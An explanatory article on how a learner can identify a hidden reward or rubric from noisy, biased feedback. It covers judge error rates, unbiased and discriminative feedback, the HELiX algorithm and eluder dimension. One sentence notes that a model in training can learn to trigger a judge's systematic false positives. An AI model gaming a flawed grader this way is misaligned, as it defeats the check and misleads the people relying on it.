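# Identifying the True Reward or Rubric from Noisy and Imperfect Feedback

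## What is being identified, and what can be wrong with the feedback?

Learning from imperfect feedback means working out what a task rewards when nobody states the reward and the people or programs that comment on each attempt make mistakes. The problem arises in machine learning, where developers train language models such as ChatGPT on the verdicts of human raters, automatic checkers and other models. Researchers studied similar problems earlier in econometrics, medical testing and peer review.

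A writer who sends short stories to a magazine faces a small version of this problem. The editor does not publish the magazine's standards, so the writer tries to guess them from each acceptance or rejection, which sometimes comes with a note such as "too much dialogue". In the field's terms, the writer is the *learner* and each story is an *action*. The *reward* is a number for how good the story really is by the magazine's standards, and the writer never sees it. A *hypothesis* is a candidate description of those standards, complete enough to determine the reward of every possible story. A hypothesis written as a list of criteria, often with weights, is a *rubric*. The editor is the *judge*, the term for any person, program or model that gives a verdict, score or comparison. The note is a *critique*, feedback in words about what is right or wrong with the action.

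An editor's verdicts don't always match the editor's standards. A tired editor can reject a story that meets every standard the magazine has, and the writer has to infer those standards from the verdicts alone.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) formalize this situation in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In each round, their learner takes an action, receives feedback and earns a reward it cannot see. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, the hypothesis class, and can work out what reward each one implies for any action. It does not need to know how the judge produces its feedback, but it does need a way to check a hypothesis against that feedback. Xu and colleagues use a *consistency loss* (their term is hypothesis verifier loss), a number from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a contradiction. Suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability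 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and a learner who bets on heads hears "match", meaning the coin landed heads. The hypothesis of probability 0 gets a loss of 1, because it rules out heads. The other two get a loss of 0, which is weak support because it means only that nothing has contradicted them yet.

All of this assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class the learner considers. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the same assumption in classical learning theory, where the learner knows a class of possible rules and is promised that the real rule belongs to it. For example, a writer who has never considered that the editor dislikes first-person narration will not arrive at that explanation by ruling out others.

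### Noise and bias

*Noise* is random error around the right answer, as when an editor accepts a story on Monday but rejects it on Friday. These errors cancel over many readings. *Bias* is error that remains in the average, as when an editor marks down every unknown author on every reading.

Real editorial decisions contain both noise and bias. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two independent committees each. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, report that the committees disagreed about acceptance on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if papers had been accepted at random at the same rate. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. As evidence of bias, *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment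 at another conference, WSDM, in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions significantly more than reviewers who could not.

Rerunning a process reveals its noise but not necessarily its bias. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives the example of two committees that would always agree and still be wrong, because both pick papers by the number of references. The NeurIPS figures therefore measure how much committees disagree, not whether the average committee judges papers well.

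Language models that act as judges also make both random and systematic errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times on each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote corrects this random error, and 11 runs were enough on average for the vote to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, also favored whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions, and repeating a comparison in the same order does not remove that preference.

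*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found smaller flip rates in four newer judges, between 0.13% and 9.7% depending on the judge and benchmark, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. For the main judge, averaging removed much of this noise from the overall rankings. Of 15 expected head-to-head orderings between models, 12 held in every rerun of that judge, but only 8 also held when the judge changed, because averaging did not remove the disagreement between judges.

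Feedback can also be noisy without being biased, if single verdicts are sometimes wrong but their average is right. Feedback is *self-consistent* if it never contradicts the true hypothesis, which lets a writer rule out any hypothesis after one contradiction. For example, an editor who wants short stories and gives self-consistent feedback never complains that a story is too short. Few judges are that reliable, so Xu and colleagues require only *unbiased* feedback. Unbiased feedback may contradict the true hypothesis, but for every action, no other hypothesis fits the feedback better on average. If the editor cares about plot but one note in ten praises a plotless story for its style, a writer who tallies the notes will still find that "plot matters" fits best.

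### How much of the reward the learner needs

The writer often cannot recover the editor's whole scoring scheme, down to the number each story would get, and seldom needs to. The editor would buy the same stories whether the private marks were out of 10 or out of 100.

This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from watching someone act. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that adding a constant to a reward everywhere, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes what an agent does. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concludes that identifying a reward should mean identifying the group of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Its group is smaller because the hidden reward is added to a known one. Adding a constant to the hidden reward still has no effect on behaviour, but rescaling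 it changes how it trades off against the known reward. Similarly, a writer who weighs the editor's approval against a known fee per word needs to know the scale of the approval.

So which differences matter depends on what the learner will do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general test. Let f(R) be the feedback that a reward R would generate, given unlimited amounts of it, and g(R) the thing the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as the best course of action. The feedback is good enough if

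f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In words, any two rewards that the feedback leaves indistinguishable must lead to the same result. One harmless change on their list is potential shaping, which pays the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when the agent leaves. The timing of the reward changes but the best plan stays the same.

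Sometimes the learner needs even less, only the best action. A writer who can sell only one story just needs to know which one the editor would like best. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that optimal behaviour, even fully observed, determines a reward only up to changes that preserve what is optimal. The learner still can't tell how much worse the second-best choice is, which matters when the best one is unavailable.

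### Identification and learnability

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) traces the term *identification* to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated two reasons why data can fail to answer a question. The first is having too little data, a problem that shrinks as more is collected. The second remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. To study it, Koopmans assumed that the investigator already knew the full probability distribution of the observations and asked what would still be uncertain. That remaining uncertainty is a failure of identification, and resolving it requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

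If all the writer's long stories are also dull, and the editor rejects them with a form letter, length and dullness explain the rejections equally well. More rejections of long, dull stories won't show which explanation is right, but the editor's response to a short, dull story might.

*Learnability*, the practical counterpart of identifiability, means reaching good decisions from a finite, and ideally modest, amount of feedback. The best-known version is the "probably approximately correct" model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As Servedio describes it, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that errs on at most a small fraction ε of new cases. The model allows some error because the learner may never see some rare cases, and some chance of failure because the sample may be unrepresentative. It also takes computing time into account, so a rule can be identifiable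 in principle even if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

For a learner that acts while it learns, Xu and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. A learner can have low regret without identifying the whole reward. If the editor tells the writer which story to send, the writer loses no more reward but learns nothing about how the other stories would have scored.

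### The expected verdict

Many judges give only a pass or a fail. Two numbers then describe their mistakes: the *false-positive rate* (FPR), how often the judge passes a wrong answer, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR), how often it fails a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in *Youden's index*:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect judge has J = 1. When J = 0, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, so the verdict gives no information about correctness. When J is below 0, wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, so a pass is evidence that the answer is wrong.

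The simplest assumption about the mistakes is that they are *random errors*, which depend only on whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set these against *systematic errors*, which depend on some feature of the question or answer, such as its format. For random errors the average verdict follows in two lines. Write r = 1 for a correct answer and r = 0 for a wrong one, and count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A correct answer passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so

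expected verdict = r × (1 − FNR) + (1 − r) × FPR
= FPR + J × r

A judge with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1 passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The difference between these pass rates, J, is 0.7. An error-free judge would pass all correct answers and no wrong ones, so the errors raise the pass rate for wrong answers and narrow the gap, but correct answers still pass more often. A single verdict remains unreliable. If half of all answers are correct, about 18% of those that pass are wrong. Averaging verdicts is more reliable if the errors are independent. A deterministic checker repeats the same mistake whenever it sees the same answer, so its verdicts have to be averaged over different answers.

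The same formula applies to a batch of answers. If a share θ of them is correct, the judge passes a share FPR + J × θ on average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the raw pass rate overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. With the judge above, a system that is right 40% of the time passes 48% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time passes 83% of the time. An investigator who knows the error rates can correct the pass rate by subtracting FPR and dividing by J, a method that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Estimating the error rates takes *trusted labels*, a small set of verdicts that the investigator accepts as correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the division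 becomes unstable when J is small. A one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the corrected estimate at J = 0.7, and a ten-point error at J = 0.1.

Real judges differ in how often they err and in which errors they make. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected, a rule-based checker on a set of mathematics problems passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones, which puts J near 0.9. A language model on the same set passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.5. A third judge, a model trained to score answers, had a J of about 0.59 on other data but nearly the opposite error pattern, passing 2.0% of wrong answers and failing 39.2% of correct ones.

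These are averages over many answers, and they can hide systematic errors. A checker that rejects "0.5" whenever the answer key has "1/2" may have an excellent J overall, but its FNR is 1 for correct answers in that form, so its J there is at most 0. Systematic false positives are also *exploitable*, meaning that a model in training can learn to trigger them.

### Two requirements

Whatever form the feedback takes, a learner can use it to identify the true reward or rubric only if the feedback does not, on average, favor a false candidate over the true one, and if it separates false candidates from the true one by a margin.

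Suppose the writer gives a hypothesis a loss of 1 whenever the editor's verdict differs from the one it predicts, and 0 otherwise. The editor has the error rates from the example, 0.2 on bad stories and 0.1 on good ones. On a good story, the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.1, while a rival that calls the story bad has an average loss of 0.9. On a bad story, the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.2, while a rival that calls the story good has 0.8. The true hypothesis therefore has a much lower average loss wherever the two disagree, even though the editor regularly contradicts it.

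If the editor becomes more lenient and passes 60% of bad stories, J is still 0.3, so the verdicts still carry information. But on bad stories the true rubric has a loss of 0.6 and the rival has a loss of 0.4, so the rival fits better. This is partly the fault of the scoring. A writer who knew the editor's habits could compare the pass rate with the 90% expected for good stories and the 60% expected for bad ones, and the true rubric would again fit better. The first requirement therefore applies jointly to the judge and the measure of fit.

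The second condition can fail while the first holds. If an editor answers every submission with the same form letter, the true hypothesis never fits worse than a false one, but the writer learns nothing because every hypothesis fits equally well. Xu and colleagues call feedback *discriminative* when it prevents this. If a false hypothesis gets an action's reward wrong, its average loss on that action must exceed the lowest achievable average loss by a margin that grows at least with the square of the error. The smaller the margin, the more verdicts the learner needs to distinguish it from noise. Even with discriminative feedback, the writer has to send stories on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, because a story need not produce any margin if they all assign it the same reward.

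## Can the true hypothesis survive critiques that sometimes contradict it?

The true hypothesis can survive if the learner doesn't discard a hypothesis over a single contradiction. Xu and colleagues prove this for a learner that adds up the evidence against each hypothesis and discards only those whose total is well above the lowest. The probability that this learner keeps the true hypothesis can be set in advance to any level, such as 95%. The proof requires unbiased feedback.

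### The model

In Xu and colleagues' model, the feedback is text drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the action, so the same story can get different notes from the same editor on different days. The hidden reward lies between 0 and 1 and is used only to measure how well the learner did.

A hypothesis η determines both the reward r_η(a) and the distribution of the feedback f_η(a) for every action a. Under a given hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward but not the feedback. For example, a writer who supposes that an editor wants ghost stories under 3,000 words can tell how well any story would do, but can't predict how the editor would word a rejection of a 5,000-word romance. When the learner is a program, a language model can judge what reward a hypothesis implies.

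Xu and colleagues treat the distribution of the feedback as unknown because such comments are hard to model accurately. In partial monitoring, an older framework, the learner also gets only indirect signals of the reward but knows how each action produces them.

If the writer knew how likely each note was under each hypothesis, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis given the notes. Without those likelihoods, the writer has to rely on the consistency loss ℓ(a, o, η), where η is the hypothesis and o is the feedback on action a.

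### What a loss of zero means

Xu and colleagues compare the loss to a unit test, a short program that checks software for one particular failure. Software that passes the test may still fail in other ways, and a loss of zero likewise shows only that there is no contradiction.

The coin game, with candidate probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for heads, shows that a hypothesis can pass despite strong evidence against it. No sequence of heads and tails can rule out 0.1 or 0.5, since both allow every sequence. If the coin is fair and about 500 of a thousand tosses land heads, the hypothesis of 0.1 still has a total loss of 0.

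More informative feedback can help. Suppose the judge says "miss" and adds that the coin seems to favour tails. A loss that uses this remark can count it against 0.5 as well.

With feedback in words, the learner also has to decide whether a critique contradicts a hypothesis or is compatible with it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a program that recommends films and is testing the guess that the user wants one from the 1980s. The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts the guess, but "I wanted a comedy" only adds a requirement, since a comedy could still be from the 1980s. A program that counts both replies as contradictions adds its own errors to the user's. In Xu and colleagues' model, these misreadings have the same effect as a judge's mistakes, because both reach the learner through the loss. Like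 a judge's mistakes, they are tolerable as long as they do not favour a false hypothesis on average.

### Self-consistent and unbiased feedback

Feedback is self-consistent if a hypothesis never has any loss on the feedback that it generates itself. In symbols, with O standing for feedback drawn at random from f_η(a),

E[ℓ(a, O, η)] = 0 for every action a and every hypothesis η,

where E denotes the average over the random feedback. Since a loss can't be negative, an average of zero means that the loss is always zero. Unbiased feedback has to meet only the weaker condition that no other hypothesis has a lower average loss:

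E[ℓ(a, O, η)] ≤ E[ℓ(a, O, η′)] for every action a and all hypotheses η and η′.

The condition covers every hypothesis because nobody knows beforehand which one is true.

A different loss for the coin game shows that feedback can be unbiased without being self-consistent. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.1 and the learner always bets on heads. A match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, and the loss is the squared difference between this score and the probability of a match under the hypothesis. The true hypothesis then has a loss of 0.81 after a head and 0.01 after a tail, for an average of 0.09. Its loss is never zero, so the feedback is not self-consistent. The feedback is still unbiased because the true hypothesis has the lowest average loss, compared with 0.10 for the hypothesis of 0 and 0.25 for the hypothesis of 0.5. Xu and colleagues prove that this squared loss keeps feedback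 unbiased whenever the hidden reward is the average of a score that the learner can read from the feedback.

If the learner uses the absolute difference instead of its square, the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.18, while the hypothesis that the coin never lands heads has an average loss of only 0.10. The false hypothesis now fits better entirely because of the learner's choice of loss, since the judge has reported every toss accurately.

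### Why the condition must hold for every action

It is not enough for the true hypothesis to fit the feedback better on average over all actions, because the learner chooses which actions to take. Suppose the editor's notes give the true hypothesis an average loss of 0.2 and a rival 0.4 on most stories, but 0.5 and 0.3 on ghost stories. If one story in ten is a ghost story, the true hypothesis still has the lower average loss overall, 0.23 against 0.39.

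If a writer sends a fixed mix of stories in those proportions, the true hypothesis will come out ahead. But suppose the rival hypothesis is that the editor loves ghost stories. A writer who takes it seriously will send more of them. Each ghost story adds, on average, 0.2 more to the true hypothesis's total than to the rival's, so acting on the rival hypothesis makes it fit better.

### Why strict elimination fails

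When feedback is self-consistent, the writer can discard a hypothesis at the first contradiction. Candidate elimination, which Tom Mitchell described in 1982, is a well-known method of this kind. It is fast but fails when the feedback contains noise.

Suppose each note has a 20% chance of contradicting the true hypothesis, independently of the others, and the writer discards any hypothesis that a note contradicts. The true hypothesis survives one round with probability 0.8 and ten rounds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A more careful judge only delays the loss. With a 1% chance of contradiction per note, the writer still discards the true hypothesis within 100 rounds about 63% of the time.

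False hypotheses don't last either. A rival that each note contradicts with probability 0.35 is eliminated within ten rounds almost 99% of the time. So if the true hypothesis and this rival are the only candidates, the writer will have none left in at least 88% of cases. The writer can tell from an empty list that something went wrong, but gets no such warning if a false hypothesis outlasts the true one.

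Strict elimination can still work in a limited role. Li and colleagues use it in TRACE, an algorithm that builds a list of a user's requirements one at a time. When a reply suggests a requirement, such as a film from the 1990s, TRACE first makes several recommendations that meet it, and adds it to the list only if none of the replies to them contradicts the list. This protects against misread replies, since a wrong requirement on the list would permanently exclude good films. On a film-recommendation task, TRACE found a suitable film 73% of the time with at most 20 recommendations. The other prompting methods tested reached at most 42% with the same feedback.

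But a single contradiction ends a test, and the proofs for TRACE assume that feedback never contradicts a list of requirements that still allows a best answer. If 20% of replies wrongly contradicted a true requirement, a ten-round test would reject that requirement 89% of the time, as with the writer's hypotheses. TRACE could test it again only after adding another requirement to the list.

### Discarding only what falls far behind

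Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, compares running totals instead. After each round it does the following:

1. It adds up each hypothesis's losses over all rounds so far.
2. It finds the smallest total.
3. It keeps every hypothesis whose total is within a certain tolerance of the smallest.
4. It discards the rest for good.

Noise raises every hypothesis's loss, so each total has to be compared with the smallest one. If a hypothesis had a total of 200 after 1,000 rounds, that would be strong evidence against it if another hypothesis had a total of 5, but not if no other hypothesis had less than 200.

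For a finite list of hypotheses, the tolerance after T rounds is

β = √(2T × ln(10 × |H| × T² / 3δ)),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the risk of losing the truth that the learner is willing to accept. With 100 hypotheses and a risk of 5%, the formula gives the values below. The last column shows how far behind the truth a rival would be, on average, if it lost 0.15 more per round.

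| Rounds | Tolerance | Tolerance per round | Rival's average deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 213 | 0.21 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 738 | 0.07 | 1,500 |

The rival's deficit grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the tolerance grows roughly with the square root of that number. The deficit starts smaller but eventually exceeds the tolerance, here after about 2,150 rounds.

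The number of hypotheses matters much less, because the tolerance depends on it only through a logarithm. At 1,000 rounds, increasing the list from 100 hypotheses to a million would raise the tolerance only from 213 to 252.

The rule is very cautious at the start. With 100 hypotheses, it can't discard any in the first 31 rounds, even if every note contradicts one hypothesis and fits another perfectly. A writer who knew the feedback was self-consistent could have discarded the contradicted hypothesis after one note.

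### Why the truth stays on the list

The proof first compares the true hypothesis with a single rival. In each round, the true hypothesis's loss minus the rival's lies between −1 and 1. This difference is the sum of its average for the action taken and that round's random deviation from the average. When feedback is unbiased, the average is never above zero, whatever the action, so the true hypothesis's total loss can exceed the rival's only through random deviations.

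The luck averages zero in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A running total of such terms is a *martingale*. One example is a gambler's winnings in a casino where every game is fair. The gambler can switch games after a losing streak, just as the writer can switch to another kind of story after a bad note, but no strategy gives an expected profit. Gains and losses mostly cancel, so after T rounds the total is typically around √T in size rather than T.

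A standard result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, turns this into a bound. For differences between −1 and 1, the total luck after T rounds is larger than

√(2T × ln(2/δ))

in either direction with probability at most δ. After 1,000 rounds, with δ at 5%, this comes to 86.

That figure covers one rival in one round. HELiX never restores a discarded hypothesis, so the true hypothesis has to stay within the tolerance of every rival in every round. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the 5% risk equally among the hypotheses and assign round T a fraction 3/(5T²) of each share. These fractions add up to slightly less than 1 over infinitely many rounds, so the total risk stays below 5% however long the learner continues. Putting the smaller risks into the bound gives the formula for β and raises the figure at 1,000 rounds from 86 to 213.

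With probability at least 95%, then, the true hypothesis's total never exceeds the smallest rival total by more than the tolerance, so HELiX never discards the true hypothesis.

The list of hypotheses can also be infinite, for example if a rubric's weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Dividing the risk equally would then leave nothing for each hypothesis. Xu and colleagues instead group hypotheses whose losses never differ by more than a small amount α, and count the groups. They add 2αT to the tolerance to cover the differences within a group. Hypotheses whose losses never differ count as equivalent, so the learner doesn't need to choose between "keep it short" and "no long stories" if they always give the same loss.

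### How long until the truth is ahead?

Staying on the list is a modest achievement, and the writer would like to see the truth at the top of it. Suppose the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.20 per round, a rival has 0.35, and the rounds are independent. The truth gains 0.15 on the rival per round on average, but it may be behind after a few unlucky notes. Hoeffding's inequality, the version of the bound for independent rounds, limits the probability that the truth is not ahead after n rounds:

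probability ≤ exp(−n × 0.15² / 2)

This is at most 5% when n is at least 2 × ln(20) / 0.15², or about 266.3, so after 267 rounds the writer can be 95% confident that the truth has the lower total. The required number of rounds is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so half the gap would require four times as many rounds.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so 267 rounds is a conservative figure. If every loss is either 0 or 1, and the notes contradict the two hypotheses independently, the truth is ahead with 95% probability after a little over 50 rounds. But the writer usually has more than one rival to consider. With 99 rivals that each average a loss of 0.35, the Hoeffding calculation gives 675 rounds for the truth to be ahead of all of them.

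These figures are far below the 2,150 rounds it takes for the same rival's average deficit to pass the tolerance under the tolerant rule. A writer who checks the totals once, after a number of rounds chosen in advance, only has to allow for chance errors at that point. HELiX has to allow for them in every round, because it checks after each one and its rejections are permanent. A false hypothesis that HELiX keeps may do little harm if it agrees with the true one about which action is best. How quickly HELiX rejects false hypotheses depends on how clearly the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses, and so does the learner's regret.

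### What the proof needs from the noise

The proof sets no limit on how often the judge contradicts the truth. The true hypothesis could have an average loss of 0.7 and still survive, as long as no rival has a lower average loss on any action.

The noise must be independent across rounds. Once the learner has chosen an action, earlier feedback must not affect the distribution of the next reply. An editor whose bad mood lasts a month breaks this condition, because 20 harsh notes from that month are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. If a judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular story, and the mistake favours a rival hypothesis, it breaks the unbiasedness condition instead, because the error never averages out on that story.

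The loss also has to have an upper limit. Because it can't exceed 1, a single bizarre critique can add at most 1 to the true hypothesis's total loss relative to any rival's. Without a limit, one critique could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

Finally, the list has to contain the true hypothesis. If it doesn't, HELiX keeps whichever false hypothesis has the smallest total loss. The totals alone may not reveal this problem, because an average loss of 0.4 for the best hypothesis could mean that the judge is noisy or that the true hypothesis is missing.

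*No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) drops this assumption in a related problem. A program sees example strings and has to generate new ones that are valid in the same language, but it never finds out whether its own strings are valid. The examples may contain errors, and there may be no candidate language that fits them all. The program succeeds if, in the long run, its strings are invalid no more often than the examples are, whichever candidate language is used to judge them. It can do this without identifying a true language.

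Xu and colleagues' guarantee still assumes that a true hypothesis generates the feedback. They leave open what a learner can achieve when feedback comes from an arbitrary or hostile source. A small bias is less serious because the guarantee weakens gradually as the bias grows.

### Are real critiques unbiased?

There is little direct evidence on this. Xu and colleagues tested one consequence of the assumption in Battleship, a game in which the player must find hidden ships on a grid. In their practical version of HELiX, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. The researchers checked ten games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the proposals in about 96% of steps.

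The result is an encouraging sign that the model can keep track of the evidence, but it doesn't test the tolerance against a noisy judge, because the game reports hits and misses accurately. The practical version also asks the model for hypotheses that fit, without calculating any totals.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems using numerical rewards and critiques. Most of the critiques came from a more fallible judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their theoretical analysis assumes that critiques are unbiased, but they did not measure whether GPT-4o's were. With step-by-step critiques, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 47.1% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for the best method using numerical rewards alone.

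Zhang and colleagues also reversed the critiques' conclusions, so that "correct" became "incorrect" and vice versa. The model's output became much more random during training and its performance fell, which shows that the critiques' content mattered. But reversed verdicts are an extreme form of bias, because they are wrong more often than right, and the experiment can't rule out milder biases in the original critiques. A critic that regularly overlooked one type of mistake could still have improved the average score.

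## When does feedback rule out the false hypotheses, and how quickly?

Keeping the true hypothesis on the list achieves little if all the false ones stay too. This can happen even with unbiased feedback, because the definition allows false hypotheses to tie with the true one. Suppose the consistency loss is 0.3 for every hypothesis, whatever the action and the feedback. The feedback is unbiased because no false hypothesis has a lower average loss than the true one, but the total losses stay equal, so HELiX never discards a hypothesis. The editor's form letter has this effect, and so do detailed notes that the writer never reads.

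### The discriminative condition

Discriminative feedback prevents ties between the truth and any hypothesis that is wrong about an action's reward. Xu and colleagues require a constant C such that, for every action a and every rival η′,

(r_η(a) − r_η′(a))² ≤ C × (E[ℓ(a, O, η′)] − ℓmin(a)).

Here η is the true hypothesis, O is the feedback it generates, and ℓmin(a) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on action a. The difference in the right-hand brackets is the rival's *excess loss*. If C is 4, a rival that gets a story's reward wrong by 0.4 must have an excess loss of at least 0.04 on that story. The larger C is, the weaker the evidence against a false hypothesis may be.

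The squared loss meets the condition with C = 1. Let g be a score that the learner reads from the feedback, r its true average and r′ the average that a rival predicts. Then

E[(g − r′)²] = E[(g − r)²] + (r − r′)²,

because the deviation of g from its own average cancels out of the cross term. The first part on the right is pure noise and is the same for every hypothesis. The excess loss is therefore exactly (r − r′)². In the coin game with a true probability of 0.1, the hypothesis of 0.5 had an average squared loss of 0.25 and the true one had 0.09. The excess of 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the rival's error.

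The other loss in the coin game, which penalises a hypothesis only for results it makes impossible, fails the condition. The hypothesis of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 but has zero excess loss, so no constant multiple of its excess loss can reach its squared error of 0.16.

The condition applies to one action at a time, so the speed of learning also depends on how much the feedback on some actions reveals about the rewards of others.

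### The eluder dimension

*Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) measures how quickly feedback rules out false hypotheses when the learner observes the reward directly, with some noise. It compares the problem to a politician hiding her position from reporters, who must always tell them something that doesn't follow from what she has already said. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of such statements she can make before the reporters can work out her position.

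In place of statements, the definition uses actions. An action a is *dependent* on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ, at a precision ε, if every pair of candidate reward functions r and r′ with

(r(a₁) − r′(a₁))² + … + (r(aₙ) − r′(aₙ))² ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r(a) − r′(a)| ≤ ε. In words, any two candidates that nearly agree on the earlier actions must nearly agree on the new one. If some pair doesn't, the action is *independent* and trying it could teach the learner something. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of those before it, at some precision no finer than ε.

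Suppose an editor's reward is a weighted sum of marks for plot, style and pace, and the writer can see both the marks and the exact reward. Three well-chosen stories are then enough to work out the weights, and the writer can use them to calculate the reward of every other story from its marks, even if there are thousands.

At the other extreme, suppose the editor will buy exactly one of the writer's 1,000 stories, and nothing about the other stories indicates which one. Each rejection eliminates only one story, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. Russo and Van Roy use a similar example to show that finding a good action can be much harder than predicting rewards. Without learning anything, the writer can predict "rejected" for every story and be right 99.9% of the time, but finding the story that sells takes about 500 submissions on average. The VC dimension, the standard measure of difficulty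 for prediction, is only 1.

### From feedback to reward

A learner that sees only critiques can't compare hypotheses by the rewards it has observed. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the squared reward differences on the earlier actions with excess losses. In their version, an action a is dependent on earlier actions if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ with

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓmin(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²

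also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε, where η′ generates the feedback O and ℓmin is the lowest average loss on that feedback. The longest sequence of independent actions then gives the *transfer eluder dimension*. It is small when a hypothesis that fits the feedback on a few actions must also be nearly right about the reward of all the others.

With a constant loss, the dimension is infinite. Every excess loss is zero, so feedback cannot distinguish two hypotheses that disagree about a story's reward. However many times the writer submits that story, it still counts as independent of all the earlier attempts.

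Xu and colleagues prove that when feedback is discriminative, and after multiplying the loss by C, the transfer eluder dimension is at most the ordinary eluder dimension of the rewards, so it is finite whenever the ordinary one is. A small excess loss then forces the squared reward differences to be small, so any action that is independent under the feedback is also independent under the reward. By this measure, learning from discriminative critiques is no harder than learning from the reward itself.

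### The value of a more informative critique

Critiques can also make the problem much easier. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics problem whose solution has L steps, each with S options. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of magnitude of the transfer eluder dimension for four kinds of feedback, with figures for L = 5 and S = 10.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 options |
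|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | S × L | 50 |
| Position and correction of the first error | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 |

With only the reward, the learner has to try whole solutions one by one, since a solution with four correct steps gets the same 0 as one with none. If a critique gives the position of the first error, the learner knows that all the steps before it are correct. By keeping those and changing only the wrong step, the learner fails at most nine times per step and succeeds within 46 attempts. If the critique also gives the correct step, six attempts are enough, however many options there are.

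Each kind of feedback needs a loss that extracts its information. When the judge gives the position of the first error, the loss is the squared difference between that position and the one the hypothesis implies, divided by L². When the judge corrects the error, the loss counts the steps, up to and including the corrected one, on which the hypothesis disagrees with what the critique has established, and divides by L. For a full solution, the loss is 1 if the hypothesis implies a different solution and 0 if it implies the same one. (The paper's appendix prints the last two losses with an equals sign, which would penalise agreement.)

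The gap can be even wider. Suppose the hidden answer is a string of 20 zeros and ones. If the reward is 1 only for the exact string, there are more than a million possibilities to try. Feedback that marks each digit right or wrong reveals the whole string after one attempt, and the transfer eluder dimension is then 1.

The feedback in these examples is accurate. When critiques are noisy, the learner needs more of them before the averages are reliable, and this enters the regret bound separately, through the tolerance.

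### How HELiX chooses an action

After updating its list of hypotheses, HELiX checks whether one action is best under all of them. If so, it takes that action, since finding out which hypothesis is true would not change the choice. Suppose the editor wants either ghost stories or stories set at sea, and the writer has a ghost story set at sea that would earn full marks either way. The writer can send it without knowing which the editor prefers.

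Once HELiX finds such a consensus, the consensus lasts, because the list can only shrink. HELiX incurs no further regret as long as the true hypothesis is on the list.

When there is no consensus, HELiX is optimistic and takes the action whose reward is highest under its most favorable remaining hypothesis. Suppose the writer has only two stories, a ghost story set in a castle, worth 0.9 if the editor likes ghosts, and a romance set at sea, worth 0.7 if the editor likes the sea. HELiX sends the ghost story. Either the story does well, or the editor's notes are evidence against the hypothesis that predicted 0.9.

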